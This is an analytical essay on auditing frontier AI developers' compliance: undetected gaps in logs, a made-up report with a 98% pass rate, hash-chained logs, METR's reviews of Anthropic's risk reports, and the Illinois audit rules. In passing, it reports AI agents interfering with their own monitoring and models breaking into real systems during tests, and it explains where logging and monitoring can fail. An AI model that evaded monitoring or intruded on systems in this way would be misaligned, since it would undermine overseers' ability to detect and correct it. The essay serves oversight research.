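Counting doesn't help if the triggering event is missing from the log, because the count is then also zero. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that could have this effect. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where people give feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Suppose a rule had required staff to review every exchange the filters flagged. The filters couldn't flag anything on these platforms, so the check would have found no violations there. An auditor could have found the gap by comparing the number of exchanges on the platforms with the number the filters had screened.

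When a report lists only violations, undetermined cases look like passes. The reader can't tell a duty the company met from one that nobody could check.

A clean result can also mean that the rules required little. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz reports Nathan Calvin's criticism that Anthropic's compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployments. If Calvin is right, a program could encode every duty in that framework without testing how Anthropic uses its models internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the separate framework as necessary for flexibility.

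### A report in which 98% of checks pass

The following invented report covers one year at a large frontier developer. The developer has 20 duties under the law and its own framework, and each check applies one rule to one case.

| Duties | Number of duties | Checks | Satisfied | Undetermined | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every access to model weights | 1 | 9,789 | 9,789 | 0 | 0 |
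| Publish or file documents on time | 4 | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Investigate monitoring alerts properly; evaluate models to a set standard | 2 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Encoded, but never triggered, such as reporting a critical incident | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Not encoded, such as not misleading the public about risk | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **20** | **10,000** | **9,800** | **200** | **0** |

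Only five of the 20 duties received a definite verdict, and all but 11 of the passes concern a single duty. The developer can still truthfully announce that 98% of checks passed and that the program found no violations.

The developer can also raise the pass rate by encoding fewer duties. If it removed the two duties with undetermined verdicts from the rule base, all 9,800 checks would pass. The share of duties with a definite verdict, here 25%, is harder to inflate, as long as someone outside the company draws up the list of duties. But this share counts an annual document review the same as the protection of model weights, so a reader still needs to see which duties are on the list.

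### What the report should disclose

To let a reader judge a clean result, a compliance report should give:

- every duty in the law and the framework, including those without a rule, and the reason for leaving them out;
- the number of times each rule applied, with an explanation for any surprising zero;
- the number of undetermined verdicts for each duty, and the fact or judgement that was missing;
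- the reading chosen for each ambiguous clause, and any verdict that another defensible reading would change;
- the source of each log, meaning who wrote it, who stored it, which systems and dates it covers, and which entries the company has deleted, for example because a retention period had ended.

Some of this will be confidential, but the company can still disclose that something is missing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a precedent. METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can't check the redacted evidence, but the table shows them how much of the conclusion they have to take on trust.

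### The company keeps its own log

The company under examination usually decides which events its software records, where it stores them and which ones it hands over. It has a financial reason to record less, because its log may contain proof of a violation. Illinois has the same maximum penalties as New York, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

Records can also be missing from an audit without bad intent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and disclosed three incidents in July. The search, which relied on AI agents, had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic found them in August while assembling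 records to share with METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. It is much better evidence than the first search, but Claude didn't review the other 472 million transcripts, so the search would have missed an incident that left no such sign. A report written in July would have listed three incidents in good faith, and the error was discovered only because an outsider was going to see the records.

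Technical protections can stop a company from rewriting its log later. In a tamper-evident log, each entry carries a hash computed from its own content and the hash before it:

*h*ₙ = hash(*h*ₙ₋₁, entry *n*)

If someone changes entry 40, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. The company could recompute the hashes from entry 40 onwards, so it also has to send the latest hash to an outsider regularly, such as every midnight. The outsider can then detect any change, deletion or insertion among the earlier entries. Until midnight, the company can still rewrite that day's entries undetected. If the outsider keeps a copy of the whole log instead of only the hash, an auditor can also recover the original entry.

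Neither protection proves that the company logged every event. If an engineer copies a model's weights and the storage system writes no entry, the hash chain stays intact. The log also preserves a false entry, which may look more credible because the log is protected. Developers have also reported AI agents interfering with their own monitoring, so events can be missing without any employee knowing.

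An auditor can check whether a log is complete by comparing it with records that someone else keeps. A cloud company's job records might show a training run that the developer never listed. In the July break-in, Hugging Face had its own evidence, so the two companies could match the stolen credentials.

The auditor can also test the log by planting events. Suppose the auditor arranges 30 test accesses to a model's weights without telling the people who keep the log. If the log loses 10% of accesses at random, the chance that all 30 appear is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Finding all 30 is therefore good evidence against random losses on that scale. It is much weaker evidence against deliberate omissions, because someone who wants to hide a particular copy of the weights can leave the test accesses in the log.

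### What METR learned from the private version

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how withheld material can change an assessor's view. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with redactions, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. The company had rated it very low in February, according to The Next Web. The report's argument rests on eight main claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the "threat modeling is sufficient", and no program could decide either of these from a log.

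Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the internal version for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. But they considered the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

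The internal version included examples that were missing from the public one, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's overall conclusion still agreed with the company's, so a board member who saw only the word "low" would have learned nothing about the monitoring.

The review is limited evidence about audits. Jurkovic and colleagues call it relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's report, so they too depended on what the company chose to write down. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions.

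For a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had the private report and extensive other data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Publicly, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

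Suppose a rule required some action once the factor reached two. A program that took the public statement as fact would find that the rule had not applied and report no violation. With the private version, "undetermined" would be the better verdict, and the board would know that the company was close to the threshold.

### The audits now arriving

The annual audits in Illinois begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict copying and note-taking.

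The auditor's report must describe the methods used and the kind of information reviewed, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. These requirements would cover part of the disclosure list above, but the Act doesn't expressly require the report to state how often each duty arose or how many cases remained open. The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

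The audit covers only the section of the Act on frameworks, transparency reports and related duties. The duty to report incidents within 72 hours is in the next section, so an audit that finds no violations wouldn't show that a developer reported every incident on time. The auditor may still examine how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, because the developer's framework must cover that.

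The other audits come from a voluntary accord that President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX in September 2026, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Under deadlines agreed since then, which Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls and should "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

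These auditors have no deadline for finishing, so no finite log could show that a company had broken a promise to complete the audit. A signed contract would be enough to show that it had hired an auditor. The Illinois audit provision has the same gap, since it sets dates for the hiring and the publication but not for the auditor's work in between.

According to Morrison Foerster, a developer can satisfy the Illinois requirements by complying with a federal regime the state has designated as equivalent. That regime must also include independent audits. A voluntary promise to hire an auditor seems unlikely to qualify.

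### Programs for dates, people for content

Automated checks would let these auditors test every recorded case instead of a sample. Suppose ten of the 9,789 accesses in the invented report had lacked approval. An auditor who picked 50 accesses at random would have about a 5% chance of seeing any of the ten. A program would find all ten, provided the log recorded the accesses and approvals correctly. It could also run every night rather than only at the yearly audit.

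Illinois makes some of this easier by requiring large developers to publish machine-readable summaries of their risk assessments. If a summary gives the model version and test dates, a program could compare them with the developer's evaluation log. The auditor could run the rules on the developer's premises, which would stay within the limits on copying.

The auditor also has to decide whether the developer has "substantially complied". A program can report that one of four filings was a day late, but the auditor has to judge whether that matters.

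This suggests dividing the work as Arfelt and colleagues proposed for the GDPR. In the invented report, the program settles 9,800 cases. People would work on the 200 undetermined ones and the eight duties without rules, and read the 11 documents that the developer published or filed on time. They should also sample the approvals, because an approval given three seconds after a request satisfies the rule but suggests that nobody read the request.

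The strongest reason for caution is that the automated checks can draw more attention than their importance warrants. METR's doubts about Anthropic concerned the quality of its monitoring and its reasoning about risk, and checking deadlines would not have raised those doubts. A developer could pass thousands of checks on approvals and still have weak safeguards. The time that automation saves is therefore best spent on reviewing content and on checks that start outside the log. For example, an auditor might pick a publicly available model and ask for its evaluation and release approval, because a program that starts from the log would miss a release that was never logged.
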